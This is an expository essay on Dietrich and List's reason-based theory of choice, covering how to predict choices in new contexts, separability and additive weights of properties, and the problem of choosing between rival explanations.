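A longer list of properties makes the conditions easier to meet. If the list contains, for every option and context, the property of being that option in that context, then any behaviour has a reason-based explanation. For example, the agent took the banana from this basket because she preferred the banana in this basket. Dietrich and List therefore want the list to include only properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference. They point out that classical theory depends on a similar judgement. If the theorist counts a banana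 from today's basket and a banana from yesterday's as different options, any pattern of choice will fit some preference relation.

### Three ways to predict

Suppose now that the host of these dinners has watched a guest choose from some baskets and wants to predict the guest's choices from others. The method has three steps:

1. Find a reasons structure that yields every choice observed so far.
2. Extend its salience function to new contexts, without changing the weighing relation or the properties that were salient in the old contexts.
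3. Predict the choices that the extended structure yields.

*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2013), an earlier version of the paper, states that this method assumes the listed properties are defined for the new options and contexts as well as the old ones. The host must be able to tell whether a mango is big and whether the basket offers chocolate, even if no guest has ever chosen from such a basket.

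Extending the salience function is the difficult step, because the host has to decide what will be salient in a situation where nobody has seen the guest choose. Dietrich and List define three predictors, which extend the function to successively larger sets of contexts. A predictor is accurate if it correctly predicts the agent's choices in every context it covers.

The cautious predictor makes a prediction for a new context K only if some observed context offers exactly the same full bundles as K. The two contexts then have the same context properties, so the invariance constraint requires the same properties to be salient in both, and the host has nothing further to decide.

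The semi-courageous predictor ignores differences in properties that aren't salient. It covers K if two conditions hold:

- K has the same context properties as some observed context L. The host then sets M(K) equal to M(L).
- The set of bundles that the agent perceives in K is the same as the set she perceives in some observed context L′, which may be different from L.

The courageous predictor also ignores differences in context properties if they seem to have no effect on salience. Dietrich and List call a context property causally relevant if there are two contexts that differ in whether they have it, differ in which properties are salient, and differ minimally, meaning that no other context has a combination of context properties strictly between theirs. Suppose the host compares a dinner with chocolate and music to a dinner with neither. A dinner with chocolate but no music lies between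 them, so if there has been one, the original comparison can't show that music is causally relevant. If chocolate and music have always come together, and the salient properties change with them, both count as causally relevant.

The courageous predictor covers K if K has the same causally relevant context properties as some observed context L and the bundles perceived in K match those in some observed context. The host sets M(K) equal to M(L), as before. If the same properties were salient in every observed context, no context property is causally relevant, so only the condition on perceived bundles remains.

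### When the predictions are accurate

Dietrich and List prove a sufficient condition for the accuracy of each predictor:

- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, in new contexts as well as old ones.
- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if an extension of the reasons structure that the host has fitted explains them all.
- The courageous predictor is accurate if an extension of the fitted structure explains them all and has the same causally relevant context properties as the fitted structure.

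The condition for the cautious predictor can hold even if the host's explanation of the guest's motives is completely wrong. If the properties the guest really cares about are on the list, the guest perceives the same bundles in the new context as in the matching old one. The guest therefore chooses an option with the same full bundle as before, as the host predicted.

The other predictors do rely on the explanation. The semi-courageous predictor is safe to use only if the host has correctly identified the guest's motives in the kinds of context observed so far. For the courageous predictor, the host must also have found every feature of the situation that can change those motives.

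### Bonnie and fruit of new kinds

Suppose the host's list includes the different kinds of fruit as well as the five original properties. Bonnie has chosen only from baskets of apples and bananas, none of them with chocolate. She once chose a big apple over a small banana. Tonight's basket holds a big mango and a small papaya.

The cautious predictor doesn't cover this basket, because no earlier fruit had the full bundle {big, mango}. But neither basket offers chocolate, so only size is salient, and Bonnie perceives the new fruits as {big} and {small}, just as she perceived the apple and the banana. The semi-courageous predictor therefore covers the new basket, and the host uses it to predict correctly that she will take the mango.

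The host could make this prediction without knowing anything about Bonnie's experience of mangoes, because it relies on the finding that only size is salient for her. How cautious the cautious predictor is depends on which properties are on the list. If the list had left out the kinds of fruit, even this predictor would have made a prediction for the basket, because the mango's full bundle would have been {big}, like the apple's.

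Tomorrow's basket holds a big chocolate-covered pear and a small banana. None of the earlier baskets offered chocolate, so the semi-courageous predictor doesn't apply. But the same properties have been salient for Bonnie throughout, so the host has found no causally relevant context property. The courageous predictor therefore applies, and it correctly predicts again, this time that Bonnie will choose the pear.

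The semi-courageous predictor also predicts Ines's choice from the fridge with the new strawberry yoghurt, provided the context properties haven't changed, because the new yoghurt adds no new bundle of properties to those she perceives there.

### William and the smell of chocolate

William has also chosen only from baskets without chocolate. One held two small apples, a big banana and a small orange, and he took an apple. All his choices so far fit Pauline's reasons structure, so the host adopts it for him. In this structure the same properties are salient in every context, so no context property is causally relevant.

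The host now replaces the orange with a small chocolate-covered pear. According to the fitted structure, William will perceive the apples as {small, polite}, the banana as {big} and the pear as {small}. He perceived the same three bundles of properties when the orange was there, so the courageous predictor applies to the new basket and predicts that he will take an apple. The prediction is wrong, because William smells the chocolate and takes the banana.

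This failure is consistent with the theorem, because an extension of the host's structure explains all of William's choices. In that extension, "polite" stops being salient when there is chocolate, so "chocolate-offering" is causally relevant, but in the fitted structure it isn't. Dietrich and List describe the same danger with luxury goods. If an observer has never seen the agent choose where luxury goods were on offer, the observed choices can't show how their presence affects her motivation. Coco's case is even worse for a courageous host. Coco perceives every fruit as the empty bundle when there is no chocolate, so the courageous predictor covers every possible basket. It predicts indifference for each one, which is wrong whenever there is chocolate and the fruits differ in size.

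The semi-courageous predictor avoids William's and Coco's failures because it makes no prediction about chocolate baskets until the host has observed one. But one observation may not be enough. Suppose William has once chosen from two big apples and a small chocolate-covered pear. He took an apple, as Pauline would have done, because the polite choice was also the greedy one. The simplest structure that fits all his choices still has "polite" salient in every context. When the host then offers the basket with two small apples, a big banana and a small chocolate-covered pear, the semi-courageous predictor covers it, because the context properties match those of the earlier chocolate basket and the perceived bundles match those of the basket with the orange. The predictor wrongly predicts that William will take an apple.

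Even the cautious predictor fails if the host never thought to list "chocolate-offering". Without that property, the basket with the pear has the same full bundles as the basket with the orange, so the cautious predictor predicts that William will choose an apple. No reasons structure limited to the listed properties explains all of William's choices, but the host can't discover this by observing only dinners without chocolate.

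A longer list offers some protection, but if it includes the music, the weather and the day of the week, the first two predictors will rarely apply, because hardly any new dinner will have the same context properties as an old one. The courageous predictor will still apply if the extra properties appear irrelevant, but whether they do depends on which dinners the host has seen.

Dietrich and List advise observing a large and representative range of contexts, ideally something like a random sample of the contexts in which one wants to predict choices. They add that a psychologically realistic explanation is more likely to hold in new contexts than one that fits the old choices by coincidence. This advice is sensible, but it means the method is most reliable where the new contexts resemble the old. Dietrich and List prove that their predictors are accurate under certain conditions but do not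 test the predictors on real choices, so it remains unknown how often people meet those conditions.

### Sets of bundles that have not occurred before

All three predictors apply only when the new context offers the same set of bundles as a context the host has already observed, so it isn't enough for the host to have seen each bundle separately. For the cautious predictor these are full bundles, and for the other two they are bundles as the agent perceives them.

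Suppose Bonnie has chosen from baskets with big and medium fruit, big and small fruit, and medium and small fruit, but never from one with all three sizes. None of the predictors covers such a basket. This seems too strict, since she has preferred big fruit to each of the other sizes.

In a footnote, Dietrich and List describe a wider version of the courageous predictor. It keeps the condition on causally relevant context properties but drops the requirement that the perceived bundles match an observed set. Instead, the weighing relation must rank one of the bundles on offer at least as high as all the others. For Bonnie, {big} meets this condition, so the host can predict that she will take a big fruit.

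The wider version needs far fewer observations than the original predictors. Pauline distinguishes six bundles, which can form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty sets. To cover all of them, the original predictors would need an observed match for each set. The wider version needs at most the 15 comparisons between pairs of bundles. It needs fewer if the weighing relation is transitive, but the host has to assume that it is. If Bonnie had only ever chosen big over medium and medium over small, the 2016 framework alone would not imply that she ranks {big} above {small}.

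The condition that makes the courageous predictor accurate also makes the wider version accurate. If the guest's choices in the new context come from the fitted weighing relation and the predicted salient properties, the guest will choose whatever that relation ranks highest. However, the wider version relies more on the fitted structure, because it assumes that choices from larger sets follow from choices between pairs. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to choose an option when it becomes the middle one in a set, which they call the compromise effect. A guest prone to this effect might take the bigger fruit from every basket with two sizes but a medium one from a basket with three. The wider version would wrongly predict a big fruit from the basket with three sizes, while the original predictors make no prediction about it until the host has observed a similar basket.

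The wider version also cannot rank bundles that the agent's choices have never connected, such as Ines's {low-fat} and {fruit-flavoured}. If the shop sells out of everything except the low-fat plain yoghurt and the new full-fat cherry, the shopkeeper cannot predict which one Ines will choose.

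## Ranking new combinations of familiar properties

To predict whether Ines will take the low-fat plain yoghurt or the full-fat cherry one, the shopkeeper needs an assumption about how properties combine. The theory so far makes very few such assumptions and doesn't even rule out a cyclic weighing relation.

### Three cars and a cycle

Dietrich and List demonstrate this with a buyer who is comparing three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green (environmentally friendly), and the Hybrid is big and green. Any set of these properties can be salient for her. If one property is salient, she is indifferent between the two cars that have it and prefers both to the third. If all three properties are salient, or none, she is indifferent between all the cars. With two salient properties, she has the following preferences:

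| Salient properties | Preference order | Ranking of bundles |
|---|---|---|
| fast and big | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid | {fast, big} > {fast} > {big} |
| big and green | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle | {big, green} > {big} > {green} |
| fast and green | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer | {fast, green} > {green} > {fast} |

Her weighing relation therefore ranks {fast} above {big}, {big} above {green}, and {green} above {fast}.

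Her preferences still satisfy both axioms of the first representation theorem. Whenever two cars have the same salient bundle, she is indifferent between them. The unsatisfied-additions axiom never applies to two different cars, because any two have all three properties between them. Each of her preference orders is also transitive. She compares {fast} with {big} only when she compares the Beetle with the Hybrid and their shared greenness isn't salient, and {big} with {green} only when she compares the Hummer with the Beetle and their shared speed isn't salient. The three single-property bundles never occur together in one state, so the cycle never appears in her preferences.

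Now suppose a dealer offers her a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big and an Eco-Prius that is only green, and all three properties are salient. Under her old weighing relation, she prefers the Ferrari to the van, the van to the Prius and the Prius to the Ferrari. None of these cars is best, because for each one there is another that she prefers.

Dietrich and List observe that the cycle would disappear if such cars existed, since the buyer's preference order with all three properties salient would then have to rank {fast}, {big} and {green} transitively. But she can't remove the cycle just by choosing her preferences about the new cars. Suppose she still prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid when speed and size are salient. In that state, the Ferrari has the same salient bundle as the Beetle, and the van has the same one as the Hybrid, so by the equal-properties axiom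 she must prefer the Ferrari to the van. Neither the Ferrari nor the van is green, so this preference must survive when greenness becomes salient. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so if she keeps all her old preferences and satisfies both axioms, the cycle returns. To avoid it, she must change at least one preference between two of the old cars, in some motivational state, although nothing about those cars has changed. Even if an observer had carefully inferred her weighing relation from the old cars, she could not keep that relation.

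The cycle can also affect her choices before any new car arrives. Dietrich and List suppose that when she chooses between two cars, only the properties that distinguish them are salient. The Beetle and the Hybrid are both green, so she compares speed with size and takes the Beetle. The Hybrid and the Hummer are both big, so she compares greenness with speed and takes the Hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, so she compares size with greenness and takes the Hummer. No single preference order can explain these three choices.

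### Weak independence

The cycle was possible because there were too few kinds of car. Dietrich and List call a set of properties weakly independent if, whenever some option has all the properties in a bundle, there is also an option that has those properties and no others from the set. The three cars violate this condition because the Hummer is fast, but no car is fast without also having another property in the set.

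Their second representation theorem assumes that the possible properties are weakly independent and that any two possible motivational states are both contained in some possible state. Under these assumptions, an agent's preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates them. To see why the relation must be transitive, take any three bundles and a state in which all their properties are salient. Weak independence guarantees an option for each bundle. The agent's preference order over these three options in that state is transitive, and the weighing relation must rank the bundles in the same order.

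Dietrich and List describe an agent who can compare an option of every kind as having an "Olympian perspective". Few shops stock every kind of option. If some car has all of n properties, weak independence requires 2ⁿ kinds of car, which is 1,024 for ten properties. The condition also fails whenever one property implies another. If the properties include both "cherry-flavoured" and "fruit-flavoured", some yoghurt would have to be cherry-flavoured but not fruit-flavoured.

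Ines's original fridge violates the condition too. The low-fat cherry yoghurt is fruit-flavoured, but there is no fruit-flavoured yoghurt that isn't low-fat until the full-fat cherry arrives. The theorem would apply from the start if we counted yoghurts that could exist but don't, though the shopkeeper would have no record of how Ines ranks them.

Even if the weighing relation is transitive, an observer still can't infer many rankings. Transitivity lets the observer infer {fast} > {green} from {fast} > {big} and {big} > {green}. But no chain of Ines's known preferences leads from {fruit-flavoured} to {low-fat} or back, so transitivity doesn't help the shopkeeper with her choice.

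### Cancelling what two options share

A weighing relation is separable if the ranking of two bundles doesn't depend on what further properties we add to both. In the notation of Dietrich and List,

S₁ ≥ S₂ if and only if S₁ ∪ T ≥ S₂ ∪ T,

where T is any set of properties that contains nothing from S₁ or S₂ and is consistent with each. In other words, shared properties cancel. If a buyer with a separable weighing relation ranks {fast} above {big}, she must also rank {fast, green} above {big, green}. But separability gives no ranking of {fast} against {big, green}. These bundles have nothing in common to cancel, and no comparison of single properties determines whether size and greenness together outweigh speed.

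The assumption helps the shopkeeper more than transitivity did. When fat and fruit are both salient, Ines prefers the low-fat cherry yoghurt to the low-fat plain. Cancelling "low-fat" gives {fruit-flavoured} > ∅, so she must prefer the full-fat cherry to the full-fat vanilla. She also prefers the low-fat plain to the full-fat vanilla, which means {low-fat} > ∅. Adding fruit to both sides gives {low-fat, fruit-flavoured} > {fruit-flavoured}, so she must prefer the low-fat cherry to the full-fat cherry. The shopkeeper has narrowed the new yoghurt's possible places in her ranking from seven to three (just above the plain, level with it, or just below it) without ever observing Ines when only fruit was salient.

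The buyer of the three cars has a weighing relation that isn't separable. She ranks {big} above {green}, so separability would require her to rank {fast, big} above {fast, green}. But when all three properties are salient, these sets describe the Hummer and the Beetle, and she is indifferent between them. If she cancelled shared properties, she would prefer the Hummer to the Beetle, the Beetle to the Hybrid and the Hybrid to the Hummer, all in the same state, so her cycle would have appeared in her preferences before the Ferrari became available. This argument requires that all three properties can be salient at once. A buyer who can attend to at most two properties at a time could have a separable weighing relation that contains the same cycle.

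Dietrich and List derive separability from a condition on preferences, the shared-additions axiom. Under this axiom, the agent's preference between two options must stay the same when further properties become salient, provided that each added property belongs to both options or to neither. The weaker unsatisfied-additions axiom covers only properties that neither option has. Suppose a diner is choosing between steak and fish, both served with red Bordeaux, and begins to care about the wine. Her preference may then change under the unsatisfied-additions axiom, but not under the shared-additions axiom. The wine may suit the steak better, which is a reason to defend only the weaker axiom in general, as Dietrich and List do.

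Dietrich and List prove that, if every subset of a possible motivational state is also a possible state, preferences satisfy the equal-properties and shared-additions axioms if and only if some separable weighing relation generates them. The proof uses the assumption about subsets to remove shared properties from a comparison. If greenness is salient to an agent comparing two green cars, the smaller state in which it isn't salient must also be possible, and by the shared-additions axiom she has the same preference there. Dietrich and List then define a new relation that ranks any two bundles by the properties they don't share. This relation is separable and generates the same preferences.

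The assumption about states is strong. The empty set is a subset of every state, so it must be possible for the agent to care about none of the properties. The assumption therefore excludes a shopper who always cares about price, whom the first theorem allows.

### Adding up weights

An observer could compare {fast} with {big, green} if he knew how much each property was worth to the buyer. Dietrich and List describe the special case of an agent who implicitly gives every property R a numerical weight w(R) and prefers the option whose salient properties have the greater total weight. In their example, she gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for her. She therefore prefers expensive care for everyone (total 2) to cheap care for only some people (total 1). A property can also have a negative weight, such as leaving people hungry.

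Additive weights imply separability, because adding the same properties to two bundles adds the same amount to both totals. They also rank bundles that share no properties. With twenty properties, twenty numbers are enough to rank every bundle, including combinations the agent has never encountered.

The difficulty is finding the numbers. Suppose an observer knows only that the buyer likes each of the three properties and ranks speed above size and size above greenness. Both of these sets of weights fit:

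| | Fast | Big | Green | Big and green together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weights B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With weights A, she prefers a car that is only fast to one that is big and green, and with weights B she prefers the big green car. The two sets of weights agree on every other pair of the eight possible bundles, so observing more of those comparisons wouldn't reveal which set she has. The observer would have to see how she ranks this one pair, which is what he wanted to predict.

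Observing it would settle the order of all eight bundles but not the weights. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) makes the corresponding point about probability, that an order of events that fits one probability measure fits a whole class of them. In an example from *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), an event has a probability of 2/3 on one measure and 3/5 on another. Both measures make the event more likely than its complement, but only the first makes it exactly twice as likely. Such differences can matter when there are more properties to combine. Suppose the weights of speed and size are either 2 and 1 or 3 and 2, and a car has another feature that the buyer values exactly as much as size. Size and that feature together tie with speed on the first pair of weights and outweigh it on the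 second.

Preferences over lotteries give more information. If the agent ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of her weighing function W, these preferences determine W, apart from the choice of zero and unit, on all the bundles that matter for her preferences. Suppose W is additive, and take as a baseline the Trabant, which in Dietrich and List's example is neither fast nor big nor green. The observer offers the buyer a lottery between a car that is only fast and a Trabant, and asks what chance of the fast car would make the lottery as good to her as a car that is only big. With weights A, the answer is 50%, because the weight of big is 2 and the weight of fast is 4. With weights B, it is 75%. For a car that is only green, the answers are 25% and 50%.

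The observer can now add her two answers. With weights A, they sum to 75%, so size and greenness together are worth less than speed. With weights B, they sum to 125%, so the two properties together are worth more than speed. He can therefore predict her choice between the fast car and the big green one without seeing her rank a car that is both big and green. The prediction depends on her obeying expected utility theory and, above all, on additivity. Her two answers concern size and greenness separately, so he can't tell from them whether the two properties together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

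Another way to measure weights is to record how often a person chooses each of two options. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models how these frequencies depend on the options' total values and on how far the options differ on each of several attributes. If the frequencies satisfy six conditions, including separability, they determine the value of each level of each attribute, up to a common scale and a constant for each attribute. The result requires attributes that vary continuously, such as grams of fat, so it doesn't apply directly to properties that an option either has or lacks.

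### Separable rankings that no weights fit

Every additive ranking is separable, but some separable and transitive rankings are not additive. The question of whether they all are first arose in probability theory. The statistician Bruno de Finetti wanted to base probability on judgements that one event is at least as likely as another. He proposed that such a judgement should stay the same when we add to both events a third that overlaps with neither, which is separability with events in place of bundles. He conjectured that every ranking of this kind comes from a probability measure, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an example that has five basic states, as *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts.

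Stelzer (1967), in *Some Results Concerning Subjective Probability Structures with Semiorders*, works through the counterexample with numbers, which we can turn into weights for five properties of a car. Start with an additive buyer for whom safety has a weight of 60, speed 39, size 29, greenness 20 and quietness 9. Four of her comparisons matter:

| Higher bundle | Total | Lower bundle | Total |
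|---|---|---|---|
| {fast} | 39 | {big, quiet} | 38 |
| {big, green} | 49 | {fast, quiet} | 48 |
| {safe, quiet} | 69 | {fast, big} | 68 |
| {safe, green} | 80 | {fast, big, quiet} | 77 |

We can reverse the comparison in the bottom row, so that the buyer ranks {fast, big, quiet} above {safe, green}, and leave the rest of her ranking as it was. No other bundle has a total between 77 and 80, so the two bundles are neighbours in the ranking and swapping them keeps it transitive. The ranking also remains separable, because the two bundles share no property that we could remove from both, and together they include all five properties, so there is none left to add to both. Stelzer wrote a program for an IBM 7090 computer and used it to confirm that the altered ranking meets the conditions.

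No weights fit the new ranking. Suppose some did. Adding up the comparisons in the first three rows would give

w(fast) + w(big) + w(green) + w(safe) + w(quiet) > 2w(fast) + 2w(big) + 2w(quiet).

Subtracting w(fast) + w(big) + w(quiet) from both sides would give w(green) + w(safe) > w(fast) + w(big) + w(quiet). This is the comparison we reversed.

An observer who has seen the buyer's choices in the first three rows and assumes additive weights will therefore predict that she takes the safe, green car over the fast, big, quiet one. He will be wrong, even though she consistently ignores properties that the options share. If he assumes only separability and transitivity, he has no basis for predicting her choice between these two cars.

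Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the exact condition for additivity. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2011) states it in terms of exchanges of properties between bundles. If two lists contain the same number of bundles, and each property occurs as often in one list as in the other, then the bundles in one list cannot all rank at least as high as their counterparts in the other, with at least one ranking strictly higher. Additive weights satisfy this condition because they give both lists the same total weight. The altered ranking violates the condition with lists of four bundles. De Finetti's axioms exclude violations with lists of two or three bundles, which may explain why such counterexamples are not obvious.

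When there are few properties, a separable ranking is additive or close to it. Edelman and colleagues report that with fewer than five elements, every ranking that meets de Finetti's axioms is additive. With five, there are always weights that never reverse a strict comparison, although they may turn some into ties. For the altered ranking, weights of 60 for safety, 40 for speed, 30 for size, 20 for greenness and 10 for quietness make all four comparisons in the table tie. With six or more elements, there may be no weights that avoid reversals. These results show that additivity can fail, not how often it does, so a forecaster might reasonably use additive weights for a short list of properties, provided that the agent's ranking is separable.

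### Holism and atomism about reasons

Many ordinary preferences aren't separable. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018), which deals with voting on several proposals at once, gives the example of a shopper buying burgers and buns. She wants burgers whether or not she can get buns. She also wants buns to go with the burgers, but would rather buy nothing than buns alone. Similarly, a voter who supports one proposal only if another passes has to guess the outcome of the other vote.

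We can't say without qualification whether buns count for or against a purchase. Dietrich and List point out that a reason has a fixed direction only if the weighing relation is separable. Philosophers who deny that reasons are separable are called holists or particularists, and those who affirm it are called atomists or generalists. Their dispute is usually about normative reasons. For example, a holist may argue that keeping a promise usually counts in favour of an act, but not if the promise was extracted by threats. Dietrich and List note that one can take the same positions on the reasons that actually motivate people.

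An atomist can reply that these examples describe the reasons incompletely. Perhaps the relevant property is keeping a freely given promise, which always counts in favour. For the shopper, the atomist can add the property of being a burger in a bun. If burgers have a weight of 2, buns −1 and the new property 2, then burgers with buns total 3, burgers alone 2, nothing 0 and buns alone −1, which matches the shopper's ranking.

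This reply is weak because it always succeeds. If we may add a property for each combination of the original ones, we can find additive weights for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of bundles. But n properties then require up to 2ⁿ − 1 weights, and additive weights were attractive because they described a ranking with only a few numbers.

The reply is even less useful for prediction. The atomist can explain the shopper's preference afterwards but could not have predicted it from her attitudes to burgers and buns, because she first encounters the property of being a burger in a bun when she first sees one. Someone who has only watched her buy burgers and buns separately has no evidence of how much weight she gives that property. Separability over the longer list of properties doesn't help either. It lets us add "buns" to both sides of a comparison between burgers and nothing,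 but any real meal with burgers and buns also has the combined property.

A defender of separability could instead appeal to salience and suggest that buns stop mattering to the shopper when there are no burgers. This may explain why she behaves differently in a shop that has run out of burgers, but it doesn't explain her preferences in a shop where she can buy burgers with buns, burgers alone, buns alone or nothing. All four options belong to the same situation, so the same properties are salient for each, and her ranking of them still isn't separable.

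If holism allows each property's contribution to depend on all the others, no amount of experience with old combinations would help predict how an agent ranks a new one. But a holist can accept limits on how properties interact. If they interact only in pairs, twenty properties need 20 individual weights and 190 weights for pairs, or 210 numbers in all. An observer who already knew how each pair in a new combination of three properties behaved could then predict how the agent would rank it, but couldn't do so if one of the pairs was also new.

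The full-fat cherry yoghurt presents Ines with a new pair of this kind. If fruit spoils a creamy yoghurt for her, the shopkeeper was wrong to assume separability, and she may prefer the vanilla to the new cherry. Dietrich and List describe testing the assumption by adding the same properties to two options and checking whether the agent's preference between them changes. The shopkeeper could start with the full-fat vanilla and the low-fat plain, and add fruit to each. Ines prefers the plain to the vanilla, so if separability holds, she should prefer the low-fat cherry to the full-fat cherry.

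If she doesn't, either her weighing relation isn't separable or different properties were salient in the two comparisons, so the test works only if her motivational state stays the same. The shopkeeper also can't run the test until he stocks the full-fat cherry yoghurt, and by then he can watch what she buys. Before that, he can only check whether other properties, such as the size of the pot, cancel for her, and infer that fat and fruit probably do too.

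## Which properties an agent can be said to care about

An atomist can match any ranking of burgers and buns by adding the property of being a burger in a bun. Similarly, an observer can explain any pattern of choice by listing the property of being a particular option in a particular context, but cannot use that explanation to predict what the agent will choose in a new context.

### A property for every choice

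Dietrich and List call properties of the form {x in K} maximally specific. To explain the agent's choices, they make all of these properties salient in every context and rank {x in K} at least as high as {y in K} exactly when the agent chooses x from K while y is available.

Suppose a guest picks fruit by rolling a die. From identical baskets, he takes the apple on Monday and the banana on Tuesday. A reasons structure of this kind explains both choices, because he prefers Monday's apple to Monday's banana and Tuesday's banana to Tuesday's apple. But on Wednesday every fruit has a property that no fruit has had before, and his past choices don't rank that property. None of the three predictors, nor the wider version of the courageous one, covers Wednesday's basket.

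The property "the option is x" is less specific because it applies whatever the context. Dietrich and List show that a reasons structure limited to such properties is equivalent to the classical theory. This structure can't explain the man with the die, and the host can't use it to predict anything about a mango, whose only property would be that it is that mango. He needs properties that the mango shares with earlier fruit, but by using them he risks grouping fruits that the guest regards as different.

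Specific explanations remain testable despite this result. Dietrich and List distinguish two claims that an observer might test. One is a specific explanation, such as that Bonnie cares only about size and prefers bigger fruit. That explanation is false if she takes a small apple over a big one, however many properties are on the list. The other is the general claim that some reasons structure explains her choices, which becomes a tautology once the list includes the maximally specific properties. The host can therefore keep a long list and still use Bonnie's simple structure to make predictions that could fail. But if they do fail, he can always find another structure, so he can never learn that she doesn't choose for reasons.

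Dietrich and List reply that the classical theory has the same weakness if the theorist describes the options too finely. Even the choices of Sen's polite guest no longer conflict if they are described as taking "the medium slice from the plate of three" and "the small slice from the plate of two". *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, sets two requirements that are in tension here: the consistency axioms should remain plausible, and agents should be able to violate them. A sensible guest violates the axioms if the options are slices of cake, but nobody can violate them if the options are slices from particular plates.

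Dietrich and List compare this reliance on auxiliary hypotheses to an episode in astronomy. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. Yet Le Verrier had earlier used similar reasoning to predict Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Adding a planet to save a theory is reasonable if astronomers can then look for it. Similarly, adding a property is reasonable if the observer can check independently that the agent cares about it. The comparison with classical theory shows that both theories need a disciplined description of the options, but it doesn't supply such a check. Dietrich and List's theory needs more discipline because the observer must also choose a list of properties.

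### Sweet fruit and red fruit

Even a short, sensible list of properties can allow two explanations of the same choices. Suppose that every sweet fruit the host has served was red and every sour one was green, and that a guest has always taken a sweet red fruit over a sour green one. All his choices would fit if only sweetness were salient for him and he ranked {sweet} above ∅, but they would also fit if only colour were salient and he ranked {red} above ∅.

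Tonight the basket holds a greengage, which is sweet and green, and a redcurrant, which is sour and red. If the guest cares about sweetness, he will take the greengage, and if he cares about colour, he will take the redcurrant. The semi-courageous predictor gives a prediction under either explanation, because one fruit has the salient property and the other lacks it, as in earlier baskets. But the host can't tell from the record which explanation to use. If he is cautious and supposes that both properties are salient, he can't make a prediction, because he has never seen the guest compare {sweet} with {red}. Schwarz's example of coffee in red cups has the same form.

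The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a harder version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If past cases alone were enough to support a generalization, they would support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these make different predictions about emeralds that nobody has examined.

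Suppose we similarly call a fruit "swour" if it is sweet and the host first serves it before New Year, or if it is sour and he first serves it afterwards. A guest who cares whether fruit is swour has chosen sweet fruit all year and will switch to sour fruit in January. The host can test tonight whether a guest cares about sweetness or redness by serving a greengage, which is sweet but green. But no basket he serves before New Year can show whether the guest cares about fruit being sweet or swour, because until then the sweet fruits are exactly the swour ones.

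Whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which terms we start with, so the date in the definition of "swour" is not enough reason to reject it. Goodman showed this by pairing "grue" with "bleen", which applies to things examined before the chosen time if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Goodman argued that we project "green" and not "grue" because people have used "green" in successful predictions before.

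The host has another reason to leave swourness off his list, because his hypothesis is about the guest's mind. On the conceptualization account of salience, a guest who has never thought of sorting fruit by sweetness and date together can't care whether it is swour. This reason doesn't apply to redness, which the guest can see.

It also does not exclude a hypothesis with the same consequences. The host could suppose that the date is a causally relevant context property, which makes sweetness salient until New Year and sourness salient afterwards. The guest wouldn't need any strange concepts for this. People do change their diets in January, and William changes his priorities when he smells chocolate.

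### Choosing between explanations

Dietrich and List suggest several criteria for choosing between explanations that fit the same choices. They compare choosing a property list to choosing variables for a regression. The host also has a familiar statistical problem, since two of his variables have always moved together.

Under one criterion, a property is salient only if it makes an observable difference to what the agent chooses. For varied enough sets of contexts, Dietrich and List make this precise by comparing choices between two bundles before and after adding the property to one of them, or removing it, while keeping the context properties the same. For example, choosing moisturizer over sunscreen on a cloudy day doesn't show whether protection from ultraviolet light is salient on a sunny day.

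The host can't apply this test to his record, because none of the fruits in it differ only in colour or only in sweetness. But he can use the test to decide what to serve. He could offer two sweet fruits of different colours, and then two green fruits of which only one is sweet. If the guest is happy with either colour but insists on the sweet green fruit, sweetness matters to him and colour apparently doesn't. The basket with the greengage and the redcurrant would be less informative, because if the guest took the greengage, colour might still matter to him, only less than sweetness.

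Even the better test assumes that the guest knows which fruits are sweet. If he loves sweetness and has learned that red fruit is usually sweet, he may reach for a sour redcurrant when he can't taste it first. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, illustrates the difficulty with two diners at the same pizzeria. Vincent is there because it is his favourite, and Tony because he believes that the one he prefers is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. To infer either preferences or beliefs from choices, an observer must assume something about the other.

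Evidence other than choices can help, and Dietrich and List mention verbal reports and physiological responses. The host could ask the guest what he likes about the red fruit. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they are attending to better than they know which features of the situation made them do so. If they are right and he names sweetness, his answer is better evidence that sweetness is salient to him now than that it will still be salient in January. He might also be mistaken about sweetness, if colour draws him without his noticing.

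The remaining criterion is parsimony. Dietrich and List prefer structures in which few properties are salient, the salient properties seldom change, and the weighing relation ranks few bundles. The sweetness and colour explanations are equally parsimonious, since each uses one property, keeps it salient throughout and ranks two bundles. Parsimony does count against the explanation on which both properties matter, but for all the host knows, that explanation is true.

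These goals can also conflict. The earlier explanation of Coco's choices was that no property is salient to him when chocolate isn't offered, and size is salient when it is. Dietrich and List give another explanation, in which the three sizes and "chocolate-offering" are always salient. Coco ranks all sizes equally in bundles without "chocolate-offering", and ranks bigger fruit higher in bundles with it. This explanation has more salient properties, but they are the same in every context. Dietrich and List prove that every reasons structure has an equivalent whose salient properties never change, so we can't establish that an agent's salient properties changed, even from a complete record of the agent's choices.

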